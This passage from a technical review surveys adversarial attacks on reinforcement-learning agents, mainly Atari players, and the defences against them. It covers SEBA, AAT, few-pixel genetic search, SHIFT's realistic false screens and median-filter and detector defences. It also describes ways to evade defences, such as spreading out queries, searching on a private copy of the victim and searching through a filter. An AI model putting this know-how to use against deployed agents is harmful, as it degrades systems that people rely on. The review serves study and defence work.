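The generator minimises the average of −log D(s′) + λQ(s′, a), where D(s′) is the discriminator's estimate that the observation is clean and λ balances the two aims. The first term rewards realism and the second rewards a low predicted return. (A later formula in the paper gives the second term's gradient the opposite sign, which would help the victim.)

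The attacker alternates between training the critic on altered observations with the generator fixed, and training the generator and discriminator with the critic fixed. Doing both at once tends to make training unstable, because each depends on the other.

The attacker has the critic's weights and can calculate its gradient, so it doesn't need to search over pixels. But the gradient passes only through the altered image, because the victim's action enters the critic as a fixed number. The generator therefore learns which images the critic associates with low future reward, but gets no direct signal about which action the victim will choose instead. PA-AD has that signal, which may partly explain its stronger results on Atari.

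For each real step, the world model supplies four simulated ones. The victim still has to choose the actions in the simulated steps, so the world model saves playing time but not queries. In the MuJoCo tests, removing the world model raised the number of real steps from 160,000 to 800,000, but the number of victim queries stayed at 800,000 and the strength of the attack barely changed.

Training the critic on altered observations mattered more to the attack's strength than the discriminator did. When the critic was trained on clean observations instead, the attack weakened, and the return under attack on Walker Walk rose from 36 to 118. Removing the discriminator made the perturbations more visible, as measured by the image-similarity metric FID, but usually had little effect on the return.

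The Atari results are averages over ten random seeds. Each percentage is the share of the possible loss in score that the attack achieved, taking the lowest score as −21 on Pong and 0 on the other two games.

| | No attack | PA-AD (white-box) | OPTIMAL (black-box) | SEBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 34 | 6 (82%) | 32 (6%) | 10 (71%) |
| Pong | 21 | −21 (100%) | 18 (7%) | 3 (43%) |
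| Alien | 8,858 | 443 (95%) | 7,400 (16%) | 982 (89%) |
| Environment steps in training | – | 2 million | 2 million | 80,000 |
| Victim queries in training | – | 2 million | 2 million | 400,000 |
| Victim queries per step of attack | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SEBA did far more damage than OPTIMAL while using a fifth as many queries. PA-AD was stronger than SEBA in all three Atari games, though SEBA beat it on every MuJoCo task.

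The Atari table is limited as evidence because it is unclear which agents were attacked. The description of the experiments names PPO agents, while the results and the table name Rainbow agents. Rainbow is more likely, since two places agree on it, but anyone repeating the work would have to check.

The table also has no row for random noise. The cap of 8/255, or about 0.031, lies between the noise levels that Kos and Song's Pong agent withstood and those that made it play badly. Some of the damage could therefore come from any disturbance of the image, rather than from the particular perturbation the attack chose. OPTIMAL's weak results under the same cap suggest that these agents tolerate many perturbations of that size, but those results are not a substitute for testing random noise.

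### AAT and its repeated figures

The most recent trained attack is the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), which He and colleagues published in February 2026. It uses a transformer to predict each perturbation from recent observations, actions and perturbations. Training favours perturbations with a high advantage A, meaning they did more harm than expected. AAT replaces A with A/(1 + λ|A|) so that a few overestimated values cannot dominate training.

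In its "black-box" setting, AAT is a transfer attack. He and colleagues recorded 40,000 episodes of attacks on substitute agents, trained AAT on them, and applied it to different victim agents. The trained network produces a perturbation in about 2 milliseconds, fast enough for live play.

Some of the results cannot be right as printed. He and colleagues give separate white-box and black-box results for nine attacks on four types of agent. On Qbert, every white-box mean equals the corresponding black-box mean to two decimal places, and on Space Invaders all but one do. On Seaquest, the means match for A3C, TRPO and PPO agents but differ for DQN.

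The repeated means are most likely a copying error, because attacks computed from different networks would not produce the same average scores, and the standard deviations beside those means differ. The PPO agent's unattacked score on Qbert also differs between the table (2,458.68) and the text (24,583.68). Until someone corrects the figures, the results for these three games are not reliable evidence about AAT as a black-box attack.

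In the black-box setting, AAT lowered a DQN agent's mean return from 356 to 28 on Breakout, from 19.8 to −18.3 on Pong, and from 3,556 to 569 on Chopper Command. advRL-GAN lowered it to 41, −13.6 and 1,864. But He and colleagues trained both attacks on substitutes, although Yu and Sun designed advRL-GAN to learn from the victim. The results therefore show how well the two attacks transfer, not whether AAT would beat an attack that queries the victim.

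### When searching each frame is cheaper

A per-frame search pays for every frame it attacks, while a trained attacker pays in advance. If training takes Q_train queries and the search takes q queries per attacked frame, the two cost the same after

N = Q_train / q

attacked frames. The search is cheaper below that number and the trained attacker above it. The last column of the table applies the formula to the genetic attack at its cap of 400 queries.

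| Attack | What the attacker needs | Preparation queries | Queries per attacked frame | Break-even (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | action probabilities | 0 | up to 400 | – |
| Adaptive finite differences | Q-values | 0 | about 1,200 to 6,100 | – |
| Reused finite differences | Q-values | about 71,000 | 0 | 178 |
| Imitator | recorded screens and actions | 0 | 0 | – |
| SEBA | actions, rewards, the game | 400,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
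| advRL-GAN | lowest-ranked action, rewards, the game | about 1.6 million | 0 | 4,000 |
| OPTIMAL | actions, rewards, the game | 2 million | 0 | 5,000 |

An attacker who changes every observation reaches 1,000 frames after 67 seconds of play, so SEBA soon needs fewer queries overall. But when Qu and colleagues' genetic attack changes only about six carefully chosen frames of a Breakout episode, it takes at most 3,000 queries, including those that read the clean observations. At that rate, it could run for 133 episodes before it used as many queries as SEBA's training.

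SEBA's break-even point also depends on how many queries the other attack uses per frame. If a warm start or an easy victim lowers the average to 50 queries per frame, the break-even point rises to 8,000 frames. Adaptive finite differences uses 3,513 queries per frame, which lowers the break-even point to 114 frames, less than eight seconds of play.

Besides queries, SEBA's training takes 80,000 steps of the real game, about an hour and a half at normal speed, before the first attack. The attacker has to retrain SEBA for each new victim, and probably also after a victim is trained further. The genetic attack can start on a new victim immediately, but the attacker usually has to pause the game during the search. The formula is a fair comparison only if both attacks do equal damage, which no one has tested.

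### What can be concluded without a direct comparison

Pan et al., Inkawhich et al., Yu et al., He et al. and *SEBA* include no evolutionary attack among their baselines, so their results don't show how evolutionary search compares with finite differences, transfer attacks or trained attackers on the same Atari agents.

Separate experiments on Breakout don't show which attack is stronger, because the agents, the limits on the perturbation and the timing all differ. The genetic attack cut a DQN agent's return by 94% by changing a few pixels on about six frames, while advRL-GAN cut an A3C agent's return by 89% by altering every frame. An A3C agent might have resisted the genetic attack, or advRL-GAN might also have needed only six frames.

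Differences in the access each attack needs are easier to establish, because they follow from how each method works. An attacker who sees only actions cannot use margin fitness, but can use SEBA if the game and its rewards are available, or an imitator if they are not. An attacker who must respond within a fifteenth of a second has good reason to prepare the perturbations in advance. The genetic attack suits an attacker who can read probabilities, pause the game and do enough harm by changing only a few frames. It is also the only attack in the table that limits the number of changed pixels.

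The closest alternative to an evolutionary attack is local random search, which needs the same access and can use the same encoding. SimBA's results on MuJoCo and Sparse-RS's strong performance on image classifiers suggest that a population and crossover may add little. Testing this on Atari would take little compute, since a random-search control requires no trained attacker.

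## What limits black-box attacks on Atari agents

In most published attacks on Atari agents, the game was paused while the attacker searched for a perturbation, and the attacker could query the victim policy freely. An attacker facing a live agent has neither advantage, and the agent's owner may also filter its input or train it to resist attacks.

### Access to a running agent

The genetic attack by Qu and colleagues requires the victim's action probabilities, the ability to change its input, and a way to test many candidate inputs before the agent acts. A running agent receives one observation per decision, so an attacker who only intercepts observations gets one query per decision, and the game continues after each failed candidate. To test 400 candidates before the agent moves, the attacker needs a second route to the same network, such as a copy. But someone with a copy can often read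 its weights and use gradients instead. Evolutionary search is therefore most useful when the attacker can query the network repeatedly but can't read its weights, for example because its owner has sealed it inside a device or offers it as an online service.

Label-only methods such as SparseEvo need only the agent's chosen action. *RLGPA* refines these methods with a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses, during the attack, which search procedure to run next and how coarsely to group the pixels. These methods still need many queries, and the evidence for them comes from tests on image classifiers.

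*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also needs no queries. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the task. It uses these to train a substitute policy, a model of how the task responds to actions, and a score for how far a state departs from the safe recordings. It then computes the perturbation from the gradients of all three. In 12 of 15 test conditions, the attack did more harm than any other attack with the same access. In seven of those 12, it also did more harm than attacks that could read the victim's critics. The victims were controllers for simulated cars and drones, not networks that take Atari screens as input.

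Some image changes that harm Atari agents require no knowledge of the victim. Sun and colleagues tested simple ones that Ezgi Korkmaz had proposed as attacks. Blurring the screen, shifting it slightly or changing its brightness and contrast each cut a DQN agent's Pong score from 21 to −21, and rotating it by one degree cut the score to −20. On Freeway, the same changes cut the agent's score from 34 to between 18 and 27. An attacker who only wants an ordinary DQN agent to lose at Pong therefore has little reason to search for the right pixel. Searching is worthwhile if the change must be confined to a few pixels, or if the agent still plays well despite cruder changes.

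### Sixty-seven milliseconds per decision

When an Atari game runs at normal speed, an attacker has 67 milliseconds per agent decision. In *ACADIA* (2022), Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues timed gradient attacks on a DQN agent playing Pong, using a cloud computer with two CPUs. FGSM took 6 milliseconds per observation, but PGD with 20 steps took 94, which is too slow. With a graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed about 20 milliseconds for ten steps of PGD.

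A graphics card can evaluate many candidates at once, but a genetic algorithm can't take full advantage of this because each generation depends on the results of the previous one. The 40 rounds of a full search must run in sequence, while random search could test all 400 candidates in one batch. Under a deadline, random search might therefore flip more actions than evolution, even if evolution needs fewer queries. Communication delays further reduce the number of rounds that fit. If the victim runs on a remote server and each exchange takes 20 milliseconds, the attacker has time for three rounds, or 30 candidates.

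Without gradients, searching for a few pixels to change is slow on image classifiers too. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the black-box attack CornerSearch took about 55 times as long as the white-box attack SparseFool in a test on 100 images, although it needed to change fewer pixels.

Attacking only a few important frames reduces the total number of queries, but the attacker still has only 67 milliseconds for each attack, because the attacker learns that an observation is important only when it arrives.

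Warm starts, which begin the search from an earlier perturbation, help more. Qu and colleagues compared them with random starts on four frames from each of six games. On some frames the earlier perturbation worked immediately, while a random start took much longer or never changed the action. For a live attacker, the slow cases matter as well as the average, because a search that takes too long misses its frame. Four frames per game are too few to show how often a search would miss its frame, and Qu and colleagues left real-time attacks to future work.

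Attackers can avoid the deadline by doing most of the computation in advance. A universal perturbation only has to be added during play, and a trained attacker such as *SEBA* needs one pass through a network. With either method, the attacker can't test each perturbation on the victim before using it.

Qu and colleagues also point out that some decisions outside games are slower. When a system recommends treatment for sepsis or HIV, there may be enough time between the measurement and the action to run a search. This is a fair defence of the method, but it is not evidence about Atari agents in live play.

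### Editing screens instead of stacks

An attacker who changes screens before the agent stacks them can't choose each observation freely. Write xₜ for the clean image at decision t and δₜ for the change to it. The victim policy receives

oₜ = (xₜ₋₃ + δₜ₋₃, xₜ₋₂ + δₜ₋₂, xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁, xₜ + δₜ).

Only δₜ is still open. The other three changes are already in the agent's memory, and they may help or hinder the next attack.

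Suppose a filter detects movement with weights of −0.5 on the second-newest image and 0.5 on the newest. If the attacker changes one pixel by δₜ at decision t, the filter's output shifts by 0.5(δₜ − δₜ₋₁). Brightening the pixel by v raises the output by 0.5v at the first decision. At the next decision, the old change lowers the output by 0.5v if the attacker leaves the new screen alone, or cancels out if the attacker repeats it. To keep raising the output by 0.5v, the attacker must brighten the pixel more each time. For example, a black pixel brightened by 85, 170 and then 255 grey levels is white after three decisions and cannot be brightened further.

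This also complicates warm starts. A pixel change that worked in the newest image at one decision is in the second-newest image at the next, so repeating it may not have the same effect. The attacker has to include the earlier changes in every query.

Editing the original colour screen is harder still. Each greyscale pixel corresponds to nearly five screen pixels, so if the resizing step averages them, turning one screen pixel from black to white changes the observation by only about 54 grey levels. The software also keeps the brighter value of each pixel from the last two screens, so the attacker can brighten a pixel by editing one screen but has to edit both to darken it.

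Hussenot and colleagues' masks and Tekgul and colleagues' universal perturbations, both dense, worked even though the attacker changed only the newest image at each decision. Both attacks used the victim's weights and could alter every pixel, so they had many ways to compensate for earlier changes, while a one-pixel attacker has very few.

### Agents that sample their actions

When a policy samples its actions, an attack with a small positive margin can still fail. An attacker might raise a wrong action's probability to 0.6 and count the observation as a success. But if the agent must make five wrong moves in a row to miss the ball, and each has a probability of 0.6, all five will occur only about 8% of the time.

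An attacker who reads the probabilities can respond by continuing the search after the margin turns positive, until the original action's probability falls below, say, 5%. Each attacked frame then takes more queries, and the cap of 400 may no longer be enough.

With action-only access, fitness estimates become noisy. Suppose the agent chooses its original action with probability 0.50 under one candidate and 0.45 under another. To identify the better candidate 95% of the time, the attacker would need to query each about 540 times, compared with about ten times each if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6. Sampling noise therefore makes small improvements, which an evolutionary search relies on early, much harder to detect than large ones.

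Sampling actions is a weak defence against a universal perturbation, because the attacker can average over many observations while preparing it. Sampling also reduces the agent's performance if the less probable actions are worse. A policy that gives one action a probability of 0.99 behaves almost like a deterministic one, whether that confidence came from the attack or from training.

### Filtering out isolated pixels

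A few-pixel attack changes little of the image, but each changed pixel can be very conspicuous, and a median filter can remove such pixels. It replaces every pixel with the median of the nine values in the 3×3 square centered on it. If one white pixel lies on a black background, eight of the nine values are black, so the median is black and the white pixel disappears. On a flat background, the filter removes any attack that changes four pixels or fewer, because at least five of the nine values in every square are unchanged. Qu and colleagues found that four pixels were enough to fool most of their agents almost completely, so this filter could block much of what they tested.

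The filter could also delete the ball in Pong. The ball is 2 pixels wide and 4 tall on the original screen but shrinks to roughly 1 by 1.6 pixels in the observation, so the filter would usually remove it as noise. Filtering the colour screen before shrinking it is safer because the middle of the ball survives as a 2×2 block, while a single altered pixel is still removed. But this doesn't protect against an attacker who alters the smaller image afterwards.

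An attacker can also run the search with the median filter in place. Next to a straight bright edge, three of the nine values in the filter's window are already bright, so changing two more pixels is enough to extend the edge by one pixel. Evolutionary search can find such places without a model of the filter, because the fitness reflects the filter's effect. A median filter therefore increases the number of pixels and queries an attack needs, and may shift successful changes towards the paddle and other objects.

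DMBP, a denoising defence that Sun and colleagues tested, reconstructs the true screen from both the altered screen and the recent history. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in steps. On Pong, PGD with an L∞ cap of 1/255 reduced a PPO agent's score from 21 to −21, but with DMBP the score stayed at 20.8. DMBP also restored a DQN agent's score to 20 under blurring and to 14.6 under a one-degree rotation. Sun and colleagues did not test a few-pixel attack, but such a model should easily remove an isolated pixel that doesn't fit the recent history.

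### Noticing an attack in progress

A detector can compare consecutive observations and raise an alarm when they change unusually. Sun and colleagues measured how far brightness would have to move to turn one image into the next, and tested two alarm rules based on this distance. On Freeway, both rules caught PGD with a cap of 15/255 but missed it at 1/255, along with small rotations and shifts. Detection therefore depends on how the attack changes the image as well as how much harm it does.

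Another defense tries to detect the attacker's search for a perturbation rather than the perturbation itself. The defender stores recent inputs and raises an alarm when too many are nearly identical. The genetic attack is an obvious target because its candidates are copies of one observation with a few pixels changed. But ordinary Atari observations are also very similar. When only the ball moves in Pong, two successive images may differ in no more pixels than two attack candidates do, so a detector that relied on similarity alone would often raise false alarms.

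Counting queries is a simpler way to detect an attack than comparing images. A live agent receives 15 observations a second, so a search that makes 6,000 queries a second stands out. An attacker can spread the queries over a longer period, but this conflicts with the deadline. The attacker can also search on a private copy of the victim, where the defender cannot see the queries. Attacks computed in advance do not produce this high query rate during play.

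The visibility of an attack matters only if a person or program checks the input. Without such a check, an attacker who can rewrite observations freely could freeze the picture or replace it with a black screen, without any search. The few-pixel attack is therefore a threat mainly where a check would detect a crude change but miss a few strange pixels. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* explores a compromise for image classifiers, which limits both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change.

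### Robustly trained agents

Defenders can also change the agent's training. SA-MDP, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, includes the attacker in the decision problem, and its DQN version, SA-DQN, penalises networks whose outputs change much when the observation changes slightly. RADIAL adds a loss for vulnerability to such changes. WocaR also estimates the worst return the agent could get under attack, and gives more weight to states in which the choice of action matters. CAR-DQN, from 2024, minimises the largest error in the Q-values instead of the average error. All four methods are designed to resist perturbations within an L∞ cap.

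These agents can withstand attacks that ruin an ordinary DQN agent, but the protection has limits. Ali and colleagues attacked RADIAL-DQN agents at every decision. The table gives the average return, with the share of successful attempts in brackets. FGSM and PGD had an L∞ cap of 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) searches for a perturbation with a small L2 norm, using up to 1,000 gradient steps.

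| Attack on RADIAL-DQN | Pong | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, 1,000 steps | 20.9 (3%) | 252 (3%) | 14,000 (1%) |
| FGSM, 1 step | 20.7 (28%) | 0 (47%) | 247 (91%) |
| PGD, 20 steps | −20.9 (99%) | 2 (99%) | 17 (99%) |

Testing with C&W alone would have suggested that the RADIAL-trained Pong agent was nearly immune, but PGD succeeded against it. C&W succeeded on every observation of an ordinary DQN agent in the same game, so its failure here reflects how it interacts with RADIAL more than its general strength. PGD's success does not refute any guarantee, because the perturbation cap of 8/255 may be larger than the one RADIAL trained for.

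SA-DQN is no safer against perturbations other than the type it was trained to resist. In tests by Sun and colleagues, blurring the screen reduced its Pong score to −20, rotating it by one degree to −18 and shifting it slightly to −21. It scored 11 under changes in brightness and contrast.

In their 2026 tests on robot controllers, Fan and colleagues found that state-adversarial regularisation, the idea behind SA-DQN, reduced the harm from their attack, while adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead seeks to prove a minimum level of performance.

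### Why an L∞ guarantee does not cover a few pixels

A guarantee with an L∞ cap of 1/255 means that the agent keeps its action as long as no pixel changes by more than one grey level. It does not cover turning a pixel from black to white, which is a change of 255 levels.

An agent can withstand a small change to every input value but still switch actions when a single value changes a lot. Suppose the preferred action scores 0.5 higher than the next-best one, and each of the 28,224 input values affects this lead in proportion to a weight. If the absolute weights add up to 100, changing every value by 1/255 can reduce the lead by at most 100/255, or about 0.39, so the action is certain to stay the same. But if one of the weights is 0.6, changing that value from 0 to 1 can reduce the lead by 0.6, which makes the agent switch.

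Robust training may still help against few-pixel attacks in practice, because a smoother network may give less weight to any one pixel. No published work appears to test the genetic attack on SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN or WocaR-DQN. Such a test would matter because sparse attacks are a known weakness elsewhere. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, notes that gradient-based attacks on a small subset of input features can significantly change a policy's decisions.

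### SHIFT and changes in meaning

In November 2025, Sun and colleagues presented SHIFT, an attack designed to exploit weaknesses that these defences don't cover. It generates a realistic screen that shows a different situation, rather than adding noise to the true screen.

The attacker first trains a diffusion model on ordinary play to generate the next screen from the previous four screens and actions. During the attack, the attacker uses the victim's Q-values to steer the generated image towards one that makes the agent choose an action with a low value in the true state. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, keeps the result realistic. The SHIFT-O version generates each screen from the true history. On Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, it adds a car that isn't there, and the agent waits. The SHIFT-I version generates each screen from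 the false screens the agent has already received, so the game the agent sees gradually diverges from the real one, in which it plays badly.

The table shows average returns over ten runs when SHIFT-O attacked every decision. DP-DQN, like DMBP, uses a diffusion model to recover the true screen.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21 | 34.1 | 680 | 13,500 |
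| DQN | −21 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | −21 | 19.4 | 3 | 480 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21 | 20.2 | 6 | 120 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | 10.2 | 12 | 1,100 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | 21.8 | 15 | 220 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | 22.0 | 20 | 240 |

The defended agents kept a substantial part of the score only on Freeway. Denoising fails against SHIFT because it removes what does not look like a normal screen, and SHIFT's images look normal. Against DP-DQN on Freeway, PGD with a cap of 15/255 changed 3% of the agent's actions and left a return of 29.0, while SHIFT-I changed 51% and left a return of 10.6.

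Some of this evidence makes the attack look stronger than it is. The attacker knows the victim's Q-function and every defence, so SHIFT is a white-box method. Sun and colleagues judged the realism of the images partly by an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which SHIFT was designed to minimise. In most tests, they give unattacked scores only for the ordinary DQN agent, so it is unclear exactly how much each robust agent's score fell. The agents also saw single images rather than stacks of four, so the attacker did not have to keep the images within a stack consistent. Generating one screen took about 0.2 seconds, during which an Atari agent makes three decisions, though Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use.

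In Atari games, an attack that changes the meaning of the screen, as SHIFT does, can also be a few-pixel attack. Moving the ball in Pong, for example, means darkening a few pixels and brightening a few others. An evolutionary attack could search over four numbers that describe a false ball, two for its starting position and two for its velocity. The false ball would then move plausibly from screen to screen, and a median filter would be no more likely to remove it than the real one. No one appears to have tested such an attack.

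### What a failed attack proves

If an attacker tries 400 random one-pixel changes on an observation and none of them changes the action, this shows only, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.75% of all such changes would work. That still leaves up to about 13,500 successful changes among the 1.8 million possible. A failed genetic search is even harder to interpret, because its candidates are not independent and may have clustered around a poor solution.

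A defender can find out for certain whether a one-pixel attack exists by testing every setting of the pixel. Testing every setting is impractical with two or more pixels, so a failed attack shows only that one method failed within one budget.

Some defences make attacks fail by making the gradient useless for finding harmful inputs, even though those inputs still exist. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) give an example from image classification in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 in two ways. One version learned from the correct labels as usual, and the other learned by reinforcement, guessing a class and receiving a reward if the guess was right. The table gives each version's accuracy under each attack.

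| Attack | Usual training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5% | 56% |
| APGD-CE, a stronger gradient attack | 15% | 17% |
| Transfer from the usual network | 6% | 8% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 12% | 12% |

Under PGD, the second network looks far more robust than the usual one, but under Square Attack the difference disappears. The attacks used different norms and budgets, so the results only allow comparisons between networks under the same attack. Zou and colleagues traced the apparent robustness under PGD to the gradients. In the usual network, successive PGD steps pointed in similar directions. In the second network, the gradients were much smaller and often reversed from one step to the next, so the attack made little progress.

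Gradient-free search can expose this kind of defence because it compares outputs without using gradients. It can also confirm that a defence has improved robustness. When Zou and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with adversarial training, accuracy under Square Attack was 32%, compared with 20% for adversarial training alone.

This may be relevant to Atari agents, since PPO and A2C also learn from sampled actions and rewards. If such an agent resists a gradient attack better than a DQN agent does, its gradients may be less useful. Running a genetic search or a random search on both agents would help show whether that is the reason. A convincing test uses both gradient and black-box attacks, because a policy that outputs probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 gives a score-based search nothing to compare, and may resist it without being robust.

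### Newer and larger agents

Nearly all the Atari evidence comes from small convolutional networks. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents with world models, notes that most attack research covers agents without them. An agent with a world model might be able to use it to notice a false observation.

*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested this on simulated robots whose controllers learned to predict future images as well as actions. Its black-box attack resembles NES but is not evolutionary, and it uses the change in the robot's planned movements as its fitness. The attack reduced one controller's success rate on the LIBERO set of manipulation tasks from 96.5% to 43.1%, with 17 queries each time the robot planned and a cap of about 8/255.

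Li and colleagues also tested both random noise with the same cap and a white-box attack on two other controllers. One, the joint model, predicts images and actions together. The other, the IDM model, predicts the future first and derives the actions from it.

| Success rate on LIBERO | No attack | Random noise | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
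| IDM model | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 52.8% |

Li and colleagues describe the noise as much weaker than their attack, but it caused nearly three-quarters of the loss on both controllers. The table shows most clearly that these large models are fragile. It gives weaker evidence that a query-based search adds to the damage, though the gap of about nine points is consistent.

The attack also had an advantage it would lose on Atari, where the agent picks one action from a short list. The robot outputs continuous movements, so even an attacker who sees only its actions can tell how much a perturbation changed them.

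Larger models make the speed problem worse. With 32 queries per plan, the search took about 29 seconds for the joint model, or nearly a second per query, although this includes time spent collecting statistics. At that rate, a 400-query genetic search would take about six minutes for each decision. Attackers can avoid this delay by reusing perturbations computed on another controller. These worked almost as well as a direct attack, leaving the targeted controller's success rate at most 4.7 percentage points higher.

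Li and colleagues changed the whole image, so their results provide little evidence about few-pixel attacks on newer agents. One pixel makes up 0.014% of an 84×84 image but only 0.002% of a 224×224 one. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack also succeeded less often on ImageNet photographs than on the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. An agent with a larger, more detailed input may therefore be harder to fool with one pixel, even if it is just as sensitive to a faint change across the whole screen.
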